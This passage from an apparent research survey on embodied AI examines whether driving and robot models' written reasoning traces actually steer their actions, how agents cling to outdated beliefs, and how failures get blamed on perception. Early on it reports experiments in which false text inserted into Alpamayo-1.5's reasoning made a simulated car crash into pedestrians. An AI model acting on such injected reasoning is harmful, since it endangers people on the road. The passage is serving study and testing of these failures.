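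Alpamayo-1.5 responded in the direction the text called for. The effects accumulated when the car followed the resulting plans. After 5.9 seconds with the false report of a stationary car, it had covered 20 m less than it otherwise would have. On a second, suburban route, the model's reasoning described speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and the car got stuck in all four trials. With "accelerate" in place of the model's own trace, the car finished the route every time. This is an unusually direct case of a perception error affecting a car's motion through the written reasoning, and of a change to the text correcting it.

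The same dependence can be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues put an obstacle in the simulated road and kept telling Alpamayo-1.5 that the road was clear. The car crashed in all four trials with a pedestrian near the kerb, in three of four with the pedestrian in the middle of the lane, and in none with a stopped car filling the lane. Without the false text, it always stopped. The model seems to follow the images over the text when an obstacle is large and obvious, but with four trials per condition and so few kinds of obstacle, it is very uncertain how large or obvious the obstacle must be.

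The simulator probably exaggerates these effects. NVIDIA trained the Alpamayo models on real footage, which differs from CARLA's images, and a model that processes images poorly may rely more on its text. Nguyen and colleagues treat the measured effect sizes as upper bounds but expect the effects to have the same direction on real roads. ORION was trained in CARLA, so this problem does not affect its results.

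### Why studies of Alpamayo-1.5 disagree

Nguyen and colleagues describe Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning trace as strongly causal, but Manalu and colleagues call the link between its reasoning and its driving weak. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found no link.

Chembu and colleagues tested the driving models Alpamayo-1.5 and OpenREAD on one scene, in which the car accelerates through a green light. They replaced each model's reasoning with one of five rationales, which called for caution, emergency braking, acceleration, a left turn or a right turn. They also masked the images, the motion history or both, and checked whether the five planned paths spread apart. Alpamayo-1.5's paths stayed close together in every condition. OpenREAD's paths did not vary with the rationale as long as the model had the images, varied somewhat when the images were masked, and varied clearly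 when the motion history was masked too.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a large effect. Manalu and colleagues compare the effect of editing a sentence with the effect of removing all vision. That standard is demanding because even a careful driver should react more to losing sight than to being misinformed. Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect with how much it varies from step to step. The distances in the two studies are not far apart. If the 0.39 m that Alpamayo-1.5 lost after two seconds came from constant extra braking, the gap would grow with the square of time, to about 4 m at the end of the 6.4-second plan. The edits of Manalu and colleagues moved the end of the path by 1.6 to 2.1 m more than a paraphrase did, on real footage and averaged over very different scenes.

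Chembu and colleagues judged the spread of the paths by eye. A path tens of metres long can end a metre or two short without looking different on a plot, so they could have missed effects of the size the others measured. They should still have noticed an emergency stop or a sharp turn.

The studies also inserted different text. Nguyen and colleagues wrote single sentences in Alpamayo's style, either warnings that an object was blocking the lane or instructions to accelerate on a clear road. Manalu and colleagues started from the model's own trace. Two of the five rationales in *CausalDriveBench* were for turns, and the poor agreement on left and right already suggests that Alpamayo-1.5's text has little influence on steering.

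The available inputs matter because the model can use each of them to choose an action without relying on its written reasoning. Images of an empty street give it little reason to override a warning about a pedestrian, whereas a green light at an open junction is a clear reason to keep going. If this explanation is right, masking the images should have made the text more influential. It did for OpenREAD, but it made no difference for Alpamayo-1.5.

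The decoder's design may explain this result. The states that Alpamayo's VLM stores for the words of a trace carry some image information, and according to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the action network reads the VLM's stored states at every layer. If the mask hid the images only from the action network, the states of the inserted words could still have carried enough information about the scene for the path to follow it.

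Another possibility is that the text was inserted incorrectly. Manalu et al. and Nguyen et al. both checked their procedure by feeding each model's own trace back in, and Nguyen et al. confirmed that Alpamayo's path then stayed exactly the same. *CausalDriveBench* mentions no such check in its description of the masking test.

Another part of *CausalDriveBench* also suggests that text can influence Alpamayo-1.5's planner. Chembu and colleagues put hypothetical changes into the prompt, for instance that the light had been red, and asked for a new path. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases, compared with only 34.0% for Alpamayo-1.5. But only 16.8% of Alpamayo-1.5's paths differed clearly in the appropriate direction, so most of its changes were not the right ones.

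The two studies that covered many scenes and checked their procedure both found that the meaning of Alpamayo-1.5's trace affects its path. Chembu and colleagues judged one scene by eye, which is not enough to overturn that finding, and in the main text they limit their conclusion to that scene. The effect seems moderate and stronger on speed than on steering, and clear images seem to override it.

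### When fog changes both the text and the path

Most of these experiments changed the reasoning text directly, but Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, degraded the camera images and examined how both the text and the path changed. They ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 driving scenes, each with eight kinds of corruption: four levels of noise, two levels of fog, and images that were too dark or too bright. This produced 15,968 pairs of clean and corrupted runs.

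The trace changed by at least one word in 5,443 pairs. In those pairs the path moved by 21.8 m on average, 5.3 times the 4.1 m average when the trace stayed the same. These distances combine all 64 points of the path into one number, so they are much larger than an average displacement error (ADE). If they are ordinary Euclidean distances, as the formula indicates, they correspond to shifts of about 2.7 m and 0.5 m at a typical point.

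When altered images change both a model's text and its planned path, the change in the text may not have caused the change in the path. Suppose fog hides the car ahead. The model may write that nothing needs its attention, instead of writing that it is keeping its distance. Its planner, which receives the same foggy images, may also stop leaving room for the car. The fog causes both changes, and the path would have changed in the same way even if the planner had never received the text.

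A made-up example shows that this can produce the whole pattern. Suppose the corruption hides something important in 30% of pairs. In these, the trace changes 90% of the time and the path moves by 25 m. In the other 70%, the trace changes 10% of the time and the path moves by 3 m. The text has no influence on the path at all. The average movement is then:

Trace changed: (0.27 × 25 + 0.07 × 3) / 0.34 ≈ 20.5 m

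Trace unchanged: (0.03 × 25 + 0.63 × 3) / 0.66 = 4.0 m

The trace changes in 34% of pairs, as in the experiment, and the path moves about five times as far when the trace changes, even though neither depends on the other. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that their result is a correlation and that the trace and the path may share earlier processing without one controlling the other.

Random numbers could add to the pattern. The model uses them both to choose its words and to start its trajectory, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random number sequence to the same point before each run. If a changed trace is longer or shorter, the trajectory may start from different random numbers, which would move the path regardless of what the words meant.

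Manalu and colleagues tested the same model, Alpamayo-R1, on the same dataset, so their edits suggest how much of the effect could come from the meaning of the text. With the images unchanged, altering the meaning of the model's trace moved its path 0.07 to 0.48 m more than a paraphrase did. This is far less than the roughly 2.7 m that accompanied a changed trace in the runs with corrupted images. The measures are not identical, but most of the movement in those runs probably came from the images or from chance.

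The link was also much weaker when the images were badly damaged. In light fog, the path moved 13.5 times as far when the trace changed as when it stayed the same. Under the heaviest noise the ratio was only 2.7, because the path moved a good deal even with an unchanged trace. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suspect that the language part of the model falls back on common phrases when the images show little, while the planner has no such fallback. If they are right, a fluent, unchanged explanation would be least reassuring in the worst conditions. Darkness, by contrast, changed 39% of the traces but raised the average driving error by only 0.05 m.

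They also stopped the model from writing a trace by limiting it to one token. Its average error against the recorded path rose from 2.06 to 2.33 m, with increases on clean images and under every kind of corruption. The trace therefore seems to help this model plan, unlike the models that Song and colleagues trained. But the limit removed the extra computation along with the words and gave the planner an unusual input, so the increase in error cannot be attributed to the loss of the reasoning in the text.

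Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the model the foggy images together with the trace it wrote from the clear ones. If the path returned to normal, the changed text had caused the path to change. If the path stayed where the fog had put it, the text had only changed alongside it. Trinh and colleagues ran a test of this form on a robot arm, giving it a correct trace with a swapped instruction instead of foggy images.

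## Experiments in which the scene contradicts the plan

The scene can contradict a household robot's plan to fetch a mug in several ways. There may be no mug, which contradicts the instruction. Someone may move the mug after the robot has seen it, which contradicts the robot's memory. Or the mug may slip from the gripper, which contradicts the robot's expectation that it is holding the mug.

Researchers have deliberately created all three situations to test whether an agent corrects a false belief once the evidence is available. The rate of these corrections is r in the earlier calculation. Manalu and colleagues' test, which erased a truck from driving footage, is milder because the model starts from the edited images and has no earlier belief to give up.

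### Instructions that name an absent object

*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 language models household tasks that did not fit the scene. In the main experiment, each model received the task and a list of the objects present as text, without images, and wrote a set of goals (such as soap inside the washing machine) for a separate planner. No robot carried out the goals.

The researchers changed the task or the list in four ways:

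- They added a mention of an absent object to the task, such as a refrigerator in a laundry task, without changing the task's aim.
- They removed an object that the task needed from the list.
- They renamed the listed objects with synonyms, such as "pail" for "bucket".
- They replaced the whole list with objects from an unrelated scene, so that nothing the task needed was there.

For tasks from the VirtualHome simulator, the table gives the share of absent objects that still appeared in the goals. For synonyms, it gives the share of old names that still appeared.

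| Model | Absent object mentioned | Needed object removed | Objects renamed | Everything needed missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 60.5% | 36.6% | 27.4% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.5% | 31.1% | 27.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.2% | 45.5% | 36.6% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking | 0.2% | 50.9% | 7.8% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without thinking | 5.2% | 39.0% | 20.0% | 47.1% |

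The synonym results are the least worrying, since a model that writes "bucket" for "pail" has identified the right object, although a planner that looks up exact names would still fail. The results in the last column are harder to excuse, because GPT-4o nearly always left out absent objects that were irrelevant to the task, so it could evidently compare a name with the list. It failed mostly when leaving out the absent objects would have left it with little or nothing to do. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that models have trouble rejecting an impossible task. When everything it needed was missing, Qwen-14B kept 71% of the absent objects in its goals, and it still kept 42% after feedback that named them.

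Writing out more reasoning did not reliably stop models from including missing objects. With thinking switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash included more of them in both conditions where the task had become impossible. This result comes from one model on one simulator. In BEHAVIOR, a second simulator with simpler tasks, the same model's rates were much lower and the pattern was mixed. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

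A plan can also be wrong even when it uses only objects that are present. One model was asked to pick up a cat that was not on the list. It wrote that there was no cat and that the goal could not be fulfilled, then changed the goal to picking up a pair of trousers. Its description of the scene was true, so the plan would have passed a check of grounding alone.

In a small test, Chakraborty and colleagues gave three VLMs tasks that mentioned an absent object. The models included it 32% to 47% of the time when they had only an image, 30% to 41% with only a text list, and 24% to 36% with both. Having both seems to have helped the models detect the mismatch.

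In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested VLM planners on 1,250 real images from robotics datasets. They wrote 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out, such as "Give me the rubber duck" when the scene contains no duck. Absent objects were one of eight categories, which also included ambiguous requests and physically impossible ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash held back most often, but on only 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model intended for planning robot tasks, held back on 16.5%.

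Changing the prompt raised the second figure to 93.6%. This large increase suggests that the planner could often detect the problem but went ahead unless the prompt asked it to check. The evidence is incomplete because every instruction in the set called for holding back, so a planner that refused everything would have scored 100%. A program also chose the absent objects using scene descriptions written by a VLM, and Yeke and colleagues acknowledge that the VLM's mistakes can carry over into the instructions.

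Written reasoning may help to turn an uncertain identification into a false one. In an example from *PVFH-Bench* (2026), a still-image test, a model was asked about a magazine, but the picture showed a folded newspaper. The model first described "a newspaper or a large magazine", then assumed the magazine was there and worked out its location. If a robot reasoned the same way, it might pick up the newspaper, and a supervisor reading its trace would have only that early phrase as a warning.

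### Objects that move after the agent has looked

In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) let models explore three connected rooms containing 12 objects. One version described the rooms in text, such as "chair is front-left and near", and the other showed the same layout in images. After the model explored, the researchers moved or turned four objects. The model kept its history, explored again and had to report what had changed. It also wrote out a map with each object's position and orientation, which the researchers treated as the model's belief.

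*Orientation inertia* is the share of turned objects for which the new map gives the same direction as the old map. It compares two beliefs with each other, and the true direction plays no part. The measure for moved objects is more elaborate:

positional inertia = cos θ × exp(−‖b_new − b_old‖² / 2σ²)

Here b_old and b_new are the believed positions before and after the second exploration, and θ is the angle between the directions to them from the object's true new position. When the remaining error points towards b_old, cos θ is close to 1. The exponential shrinks the score when b_new is far from b_old, with the scale σ set from the model's ordinary error on objects that did not move. Errors in random directions would give an average score of about zero.

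| Model and version of the rooms | Orientation inertia | Positional inertia | Direction read correctly at first sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, text | 5.5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, text | 7.9% | 5.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.2, images | 68.9% | 34.7% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, images | 51.1% | 14.4% | 43.8% |

When working from images, the models mostly failed to update the directions, perhaps because they had trouble identifying directions in the first place. In the first exploration (last column), they had no old belief to overcome, yet they were not much better than guessing among the four possible directions.

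If a model changed its belief whenever it read the new direction correctly, and otherwise kept the old one, orientation inertia would be about 66.5% for GPT-5.2 and 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures are close to what Zhang and colleagues measured. The comparison is rough, since some correct readings are lucky guesses, but it shows that perception errors could account for nearly all of the measured orientation inertia.

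Poor vision alone would not explain this, though. If a model guessed afresh each time, the old and new directions would match only about a quarter of the time. The models must either have fallen back on their old belief or misread the object the same way twice. Falling back on memory when an image is unclear is reasonable, so it seems wrong to count it as stubbornness.

The position results are better evidence of a failure to revise. When objects first came into view, GPT-5.2 scored 72.4% for placing them from images and Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.5%, yet GPT-5.2 had more than twice Gemini 3 Pro's positional inertia. A lack of opportunity to see the changes probably doesn't explain this, because GPT-5.2 explored for an average of 6.2 more steps after the last changed object came into view. Researchers could better separate failures to perceive changes from failures to revise by showing the model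 each new image without its history, then measuring inertia only for the objects it read correctly.

The written map is an imperfect record of a model's beliefs. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models a correct map, the models answered about 95% of spatial questions correctly, so the map format can hold the information needed to answer them. But asking the models to write their own map before answering slightly lowered their scores. The models apparently had some spatial information that they did not write into the map, so part of the measured inertia may be in the map and not in the models' beliefs.

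Models also made the opposite mistake, replacing true beliefs with false ones. In the image version, GPT-5.2's belief about the position of an object it had already seen was at least as accurate as on the previous turn in only 56.4% of checks. Training a model only to update more readily could therefore raise e, the rate of new false beliefs, along with r.

#### Noticing a change and acting on it

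In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested separately whether a model could find outdated memories and whether it acted on them. Their agent had to cross an 8 × 8 grid of ice without stepping into a hole. Its memory contained one sentence for every square, such as "Frozen ice, safe to walk". The researchers then changed some of the squares, about 14% in the condition below, and gave the agent the old memory together with the whole current grid.

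GPT-4o received the current grid as text but often walked into holes when asked to cross the ice. It died in 74.4% of runs, compared with 28.0% when it had no memory. Yet it did well in a separate test that asked it to find outdated memories in text, with an average F1 score above 0.88. F1 counts both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

When Sun and Zhang had the model remove the outdated entries before it moved, deaths fell to 31.6%. Giving it a perfect list of outdated entries did not significantly reduce deaths further. But the method depends on the model detecting what has changed. When the current grid was given as an image, GPT-4o's F1 score for detecting outdated entries fell by 0.598, and GLM-5.1's fell to 0.067. Detection was then too unreliable for removing the flagged entries to help consistently.

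The setting also makes memory look less useful than it would be in a house. The agent could always see the entire grid, so its memory contained no useful extra information. A household robot that deleted its memories of other rooms would have to search those rooms again.

### Results that differ from what the agent expected

In Wang and colleagues' knife example, nobody had moved the knife and the instruction was sound, but the agent kept searching. To find out when such false beliefs arise, they collected 100 cases of this kind from two text-only agents in ALFWorld, one trained on demonstrations and one with reinforcement learning.

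For each case they chose one fact that the observation settled and turned it into a yes/no question, such as "Is the key currently in the box?" They added the question to the agent's history and read the scores (logits) that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the next word:

belief value = y × [(L_yes − L_no, with the history) − (L_yes − L_no, without it)]

L_yes and L_no are the two scores, and y is +1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no. Subtracting the scores obtained without the history removes any general bias towards one answer. A positive value means the model favours the true answer, and a larger value means it does so more strongly.

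They took this measurement at three moments. Before the agent acted, the value was close to zero, so the agent had no strong belief either way. After it acted but before it received the result, the value was clearly negative. Once the result arrived, the value rose a little but stayed negative. The false belief had therefore formed within that single step. The agents apparently settled on an outcome as soon as they acted, and kept believing in it despite a plain statement to the contrary.

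Shortening the history did not help much either. When Wang and colleagues kept only the last two turns, which included the contradicting observation, 95% of the cases still showed belief inertia. Removing old turns helped ordinary models in the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, but in that task the problem was accumulated errors.

The 100 cases can't be used to estimate how common belief inertia is, because Wang and colleagues selected them for having reasoning that ignored the observation. Wrong answers to the yes/no questions are therefore partly to be expected. The questions also measure belief only indirectly, since they rely on the model's own answers and might prompt it to consider something it would otherwise have overlooked. In a check on 100 sampled cases, the answers agreed with what the agent wrote next 96% of the time when its text implied "no" and 92% when it implied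 "yes". This agreement between two outputs of the same model does not show that either one reflects what produced the action.

Wang and colleagues came closer to testing that when they added a description of the true state to the history and let the agents continue. The belief values became positive and the agents completed more of the tasks. This means that the agents could act properly on the correct information once the text stated it directly, and that their actions depended on that text. Some of the improvement may instead have come from facts in the description that the agents had not yet observed.

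#### Writing down what should have happened

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy, *Estimate-Verify-Update*, in which the agent writes three things before each new action: what it expected its last action to do, how that compares with what it observed, and a revised summary of the situation. The summary carries over to the next step. In the knife example, the agent would have to write that it expected no knife, that the observation listed one, and that the knife is on the table.

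The table shows success rates on tasks unlike those in training. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of school science experiments.

| Agent | Test | Without the method | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted to reason before each action | ALFWorld | 47.6% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted to reason before each action | ScienceWorld | 57.8% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on demonstrations | ALFWorld | 50.7% | 56.7% |
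| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on demonstrations | ScienceWorld | 13.7% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained with reinforcement learning | ALFWorld | 70.8% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained with reinforcement learning | ScienceWorld | 52.8% | 70.8% |

The gains were small for the large model, which only received new instructions, and much larger for small models trained to use the method. Longer output does not explain the gains. When Wang and colleagues instead had DeepSeek reflect on its work several times, it wrote more than it did with their method (153 tokens against 138) but completed fewer ALFWorld tasks (46.3% against 49.8%). Summarizing the history is also not enough by itself. A method that compresses the history without comparing expectation and result reached 64.9% on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, against 70.8% for their method.

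Wang and colleagues describe the "estimate" step as a prediction that the agent makes before it processes the new observation, but in their equations the model already has that observation when it writes the estimate. Their ALFWorld prompt also requests the expectation and the observation together. The stated expectation could therefore be reconstructed in hindsight. The step might still be useful, because it makes the agent restate the observation and compare it with an expectation.

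The method also assumes that the observation is correct. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that belief updates may become unstable if feedback is sparse, noisy or ambiguous. An agent working from images could find that its expectation matches a false description and learn nothing from the comparison.

#### When the image leaves the result open

A single image sometimes cannot show whether an action worked. *VLM-DEWM* (2026) describes VLMs that controlled an assembly task from the current image and the instruction, with no memory of earlier steps. When an object slipped from the gripper while the robot was moving it, the next image showed an empty gripper, as it would if the robot had already placed the object or never picked it up. The models consistently mistook the slip for a successful placement and went on to the next part of the task. Here the agent needed to remember that it had been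 holding the object, so discarding old information is not a general solution to belief inertia.

In other cases the agent has all the information it needs and still does not change its plan. *VisGym* (2026) reports VLM agents that kept moving into a wall after receiving feedback that they had collided with it. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), a DeepSeek model had to clean a bar of soap and put it in the right place in a bathroom. It put the soap in an object called "Bathtub", as planned, and finished with one of three goal conditions met. Gemini 3.8 also put the soap in "Bathtub" as planned, but then revised the destination, moved the soap to "BathtubBasin" and met all three conditions.

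Knowing what happened also doesn't guarantee success. *WorldLeague* (2026) asked VLMs questions about each episode after it ended. In 347 episodes the model answered every question correctly, but in 249 of those (71.8%) it had made no scorable progress on the task. The rate across all 480 episodes was only slightly higher, at 76.3%. These questions came too late for the model to use the answers, but on 12 tasks *WorldLeague* also asked one model about the initial state before it acted. The model answered correctly on six, then completed three of those tasks and made no progress on the other three.

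### Robots that persist without a written plan

Robots that write no plan also reach for objects that are no longer there, so this error cannot always be blamed on a written plan. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing that the arm had to put in a basket. The arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot that had to put all the fruit in a basket. It packed a lemon correctly, then grasped at the air where a mangosteen should have been.

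*LIBERO-PRO* infers from such grasps that the robot does not check whether the object exists before reaching for it. Its successor, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), reports the same behaviour, along with arms that go to an object's familiar place after the object has moved, but cautions that these examples do not prove memorisation. They do at least show that an outdated expectation can be stored in the network's weights, where nobody can read or edit it.

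#### Does it matter when the change happens?

*CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) tested whether robots perform worse when the scene changes after they have committed to an action. Ten policies (trained controllers), none of which writes a reasoning trace, carried out chains of five instructions in a simulator. FLOWER, X-VLA, π0.5, UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT are vision-language-action models (VLAs) that map images and an instruction directly to motions. RoboFlamingo adds a memory to a vision-language model, MoDE and 3D Diffuser Actor produce motions by diffusion, and GR-1 and Seer-Large use a history of camera frames.

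Each case had three runs with identical actions up to the start of one instruction. In one run, the scene stayed the same. In another, the scene had already changed when the instruction began. In the third, the same change happened while the robot was moving. If commitment to the old scene were the main problem, the robots should have done worst in the third run.

Changes introduced midway lowered success on the affected instruction by 4.4 to 9.9 points, depending on the policy. But changes to what the robot saw, such as camera noise or different lighting, did 5.4 points less harm midway than from the start. For changes to the objects or the robot itself, timing made no detectable difference (−0.6 points, with an interval from −2.2 to +0.9). Pakdamansavoji attributes the smaller harm from midway visual changes to the progress the robot had already made. When the arm and the policy's memory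 were returned to the start of the instruction and the changed scene was left as it was, this advantage disappeared for all ten policies.

The timing figure combines the harm from commitment with the help from progress, so the two could cancel out when an object moves. Pakdamansavoji therefore also looked at where the arm went. After the target moved, the gripper turned towards the target's new position within a few steps, in both failed and successful runs. It passed through the old position in only 27 of the 150 failed runs. In most of the failed runs, the robot had evidently detected the move and failed for some other reason, perhaps because the new grasp was harder or came from an awkward angle.

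This result seems to conflict with the LIBERO examples, in which arms reach for an object's usual place. But the expected position in those examples came from the training demonstrations, while in CALVIN-MAX the robot had seen it during that run, in a scene it had not trained on. A robot may easily stop relying on a position it saw a moment ago and still follow a pattern learned from thousands of recordings.

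A new instruction may do more harm when it arrives in the middle of a movement than when it is given from the start. The difference was 9.4 points over 230 cases, and no other kind of change did more harm midway. This result was exploratory, and no single policy showed it clearly. The old goal may not have persisted inside the policy, because an arm that has already moved towards the wrong object also has further to go.

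#### Would looking more often help?

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests 17 policies under 20 kinds of change during execution. Most of the policies, including OpenVLA, π0 and X-VLA, write no reasoning trace either, though MolmoAct2, which its developers call an action reasoning model, may be an exception. Success fell by 26.5 points on average, a much larger drop than in CALVIN-MAX. However, the tasks and changes differ, and CALVIN-MAX also counts cases in which the planned change could not take place.

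One experiment compared live camera images with a frozen image from just before the scene changed. When the target moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 5.4% of the time with live images and never with the frozen one, compared with an average of 97.1% when nothing changes. It made very little use of the new images.

Many policies plan a batch of motions and carry out several before they look again. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, which tested five policies on five kinds of change, looking more often did not consistently raise success. Average success was 21.6% when the policies carried out the whole batch, 24.1% when they looked again halfway through, and 19.2% when they looked again after an eighth of it. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), which tested 14 policies, also found large losses at every setting. These results suggest that slow reactions are not the only cause of failure, and that policies also respond incorrectly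 to what they see.

In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, further training on a small set of demonstrations with changed scenes raised π0.5's success with an obstacle in its path from 19.8% to 96.3%, on tasks not included in that training. For objects in new positions, success rose only from 61.9% to 68.8%. At least part of the persistence therefore comes from what the original training demonstrations contained.

A written plan could add to this persistence. According to *Do What You Say*, a reasoning VLA can act on the last plan it wrote without updating it, and when it does write a new plan, it reads the old one first. An outdated sentence such as "pick up the soup can" could keep directing the arm after someone has taken the can away, or be copied into the next plan. The policies without traces show how much robots persist for other reasons. To find out what the text adds, researchers could move the target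 partway through a task and let the same reasoning VLA continue with its old trace, with a corrected one, or with none.

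## Counts of failures, and how they are blamed on perception

When an embodied agent fails a task, its developers want to know whether it needs better vision, reasoning or planning. Several research groups have therefore collected failed attempts, assigned each one a cause and published the percentages. In most of these counts, someone reviews a finished run and judges what went wrong, without any intervention.

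### How an episode gets its label

Yang and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's failures into perception, reasoning and planning errors. Their agent describes the image, reflects on its past actions, reasons about the goal and then writes a plan, so each kind of error corresponds to a part of its text. Suppose the agent has to put a mug in the fridge. Writing that the mug is on the table when it is in the sink is a perception error. Describing the scene correctly but overlooking that its last action failed is a reasoning error. Getting both right but never planning to open the fridge is a planning error.

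In *ERA*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small VLM for household planning and manipulation. Perception errors, which they defined as incorrect descriptions of the current state, made up 4% of the model's errors in household planning and 33% in manipulation. They had already found GPT-4o's descriptions of manipulation scenes inaccurate so often that they replaced those descriptions in their training data with text generated from the simulator's records.

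The gap between 4% and 33% makes sense given the tasks. In the household simulator, the action "find an apple" includes the search, and GPT-4o did about as well without images. In the manipulation tasks, the agent has to determine where to put the gripper. Yang and colleagues gave this agent numbered boxes around detected objects and estimates of their positions, so the 33% might have been higher without this help.

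These figures are shares of failed attempts, not of all attempts. GPT-4o failed 43.7% of the household tasks and 71.1% of the manipulation tasks. If the examined failures were typical, perception errors caused about 1.7% of all household attempts and 23% of all manipulation attempts to fail. The shares also depend on how often the agent makes other errors. If better planning and reasoning halved the other errors in manipulation, perception's share would rise from 33% to about 50%, even though the agent's perception had not changed.

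### A cause read off the text

This kind of labelling assumes that the description reports what the model perceived and that the description led to the action, but whether the trace is faithful in these ways is in doubt.

Classifying failures by the first mistake in the written reasoning can make perception's share too high or too low. Suppose an arm writes that a mug is on the left when it is on the right, reaches to the right anyway, and drops the mug because its grip is too loose. Someone looking for the first mistake in the text will record a perception error, but the arm would have dropped the mug even if the description had been correct. Now suppose the arm correctly writes "right", but the component that produces the motion misjudges the distance from the image and closes the gripper in front of the mug. The text contains no mistake, so the failure will probably count as a planning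 or control error, although a misperception caused it. There is no reason to expect these two kinds of mislabelling to cancel out.

Looking only at failures makes it harder to tell whether false descriptions caused them, because false descriptions also occur in successful runs. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues found them in the traces of robots that completed their tasks. If 30% of both failed and successful runs contain a false description, the false descriptions probably had little to do with the failures, but a count of failures alone would not show this.

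Gupta, Konan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVQA*, labelled the errors of a much newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their method has the same weakness. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on situations that agents face, and the model answered 55.7% correctly. For the error analysis, they had the model write out its reasoning with each answer, and they drew up a list of common mistakes by hand. The model then chose the best-fitting label for each of its own wrong answers, using the image, the options, the right answer and its reasoning.

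In robotics, 65% of the errors were labeled "spatial confusion", meaning the model misread where objects were or how they were oriented. In spatial planning, 62% were labeled "viewpoint gap", meaning the model identified the objects but misjudged depth or distance. Gupta and colleagues conclude that failures arise mainly before high-level planning, while the model is working out the state of the scene.

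They may be right, but the labels are weak evidence for it. If the model chose an answer for some other reason and then wrote a mistaken spatial argument to support it, the label would still be "spatial confusion". The robotics list includes a category for cases where the reasoning reaches the right conclusion but the model picks a different option, and these were rare. This shows that answers usually agreed with the traces, but not that they depended on them. The researchers also reviewed 100 labels by hand, about 20 for each of the five kinds of task, and found them accurate, but a reviewer can't check whether the text determined the answer.

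It is also debatable whether "spatial confusion" is a failure of perception. Extended reasoning raised the robotics score of another model, GPT-5.6-sol, from 30.5% to 45.5% on the same images, so longer reasoning can apparently fix at least some mistakes that look like poor vision.

### Checking descriptions against the simulator

A simulator records where everything is, so researchers can count false descriptions without guessing what caused a failure. *Dive into the Scene* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts them for the navigation tasks in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. The table gives the share of samples in which each error occurred.

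| Error | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Missed an object that was present | 46.6% | 23.8% |
| Reported an object that was absent | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Gave an object the wrong attribute | 40.1% | 57.8% |
| Missed some of several objects of the same kind | 75.4% | 77.0% |
| Missed the object the task was about | 41.7% | 22.6% |

The models rarely invented objects but often left them out. Omissions are a problem for anyone supervising an agent through its text, because a reader who doesn't have the image can't tell that something is missing. Gemini missed fewer objects than Qwen but got attributes wrong more often, perhaps because it mentioned more objects and so had more chances to make a mistake.

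These rates are high, but it is unclear how many failures they explain. Xiao and colleagues also built a harder version of the tasks, with targets that were smaller, more often hidden and easier to confuse with other objects. Qwen missed the target in 60.0% of samples there, up from 41.7% in the original, but its success rate, averaged over the four types of instruction, was almost unchanged (30.7%, against 31.2%). The comparison is rough because the two versions differ in other ways, but the additional misses do not seem to have caused a matching number of failures. This may be because a navigating agent gets many views, so it can miss an object in one and easily see it in the next.

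Xiao and colleagues also tested the models with altered images. The model first identifies which objects matter for the task, and the system then dims and blurs the rest of the image. On plainly worded instructions in the harder version, this raised Qwen's success rate from 32.7% to 44.0% and Gemini's from 68.0% to 74.7%. These gains are better evidence than a failure label because the agents attempted the tasks again with different images. They suggest that clutter caused some of the failures, but they do not isolate perception, since deciding which objects matter also takes reasoning.

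### Right and wrong names, successful and failed paths

In *VLAN*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted successes as well as failures. Their test has 1,931 routes through reconstructed scenes, each with an obstacle such as a traffic cone or an overhanging branch. For every route, they recorded whether the model's text named the right kind of obstacle and whether its planned path reached the goal without a collision. The first four columns of the table give the share of routes with each combination of these two results, and the last two are calculated from those shares.

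| Model | Right name, path succeeded | Right name, path failed | Wrong name, path succeeded | Wrong name, path failed | Success rate with right name | Success rate with wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 4.8% | 23.3% | 8.5% | 63.4% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.3% | 12.8% | 39.7% | 30.1% | 57% | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.9% | 16.4% | 33.2% | 21.4% | 64% | 61% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 26.5% | 12.3% | 37.6% | 23.6% | 68% | 61% |
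| Idefics3-8B | 14.9% | 10.4% | 40.4% | 34.2% | 59% | 54% |
| Molmo2-8B | 4.8% | 9.7% | 24.1% | 61.4% | 33% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 4.5% | 16.7% | 20.1% | 58.7% | 21% | 26% |

 

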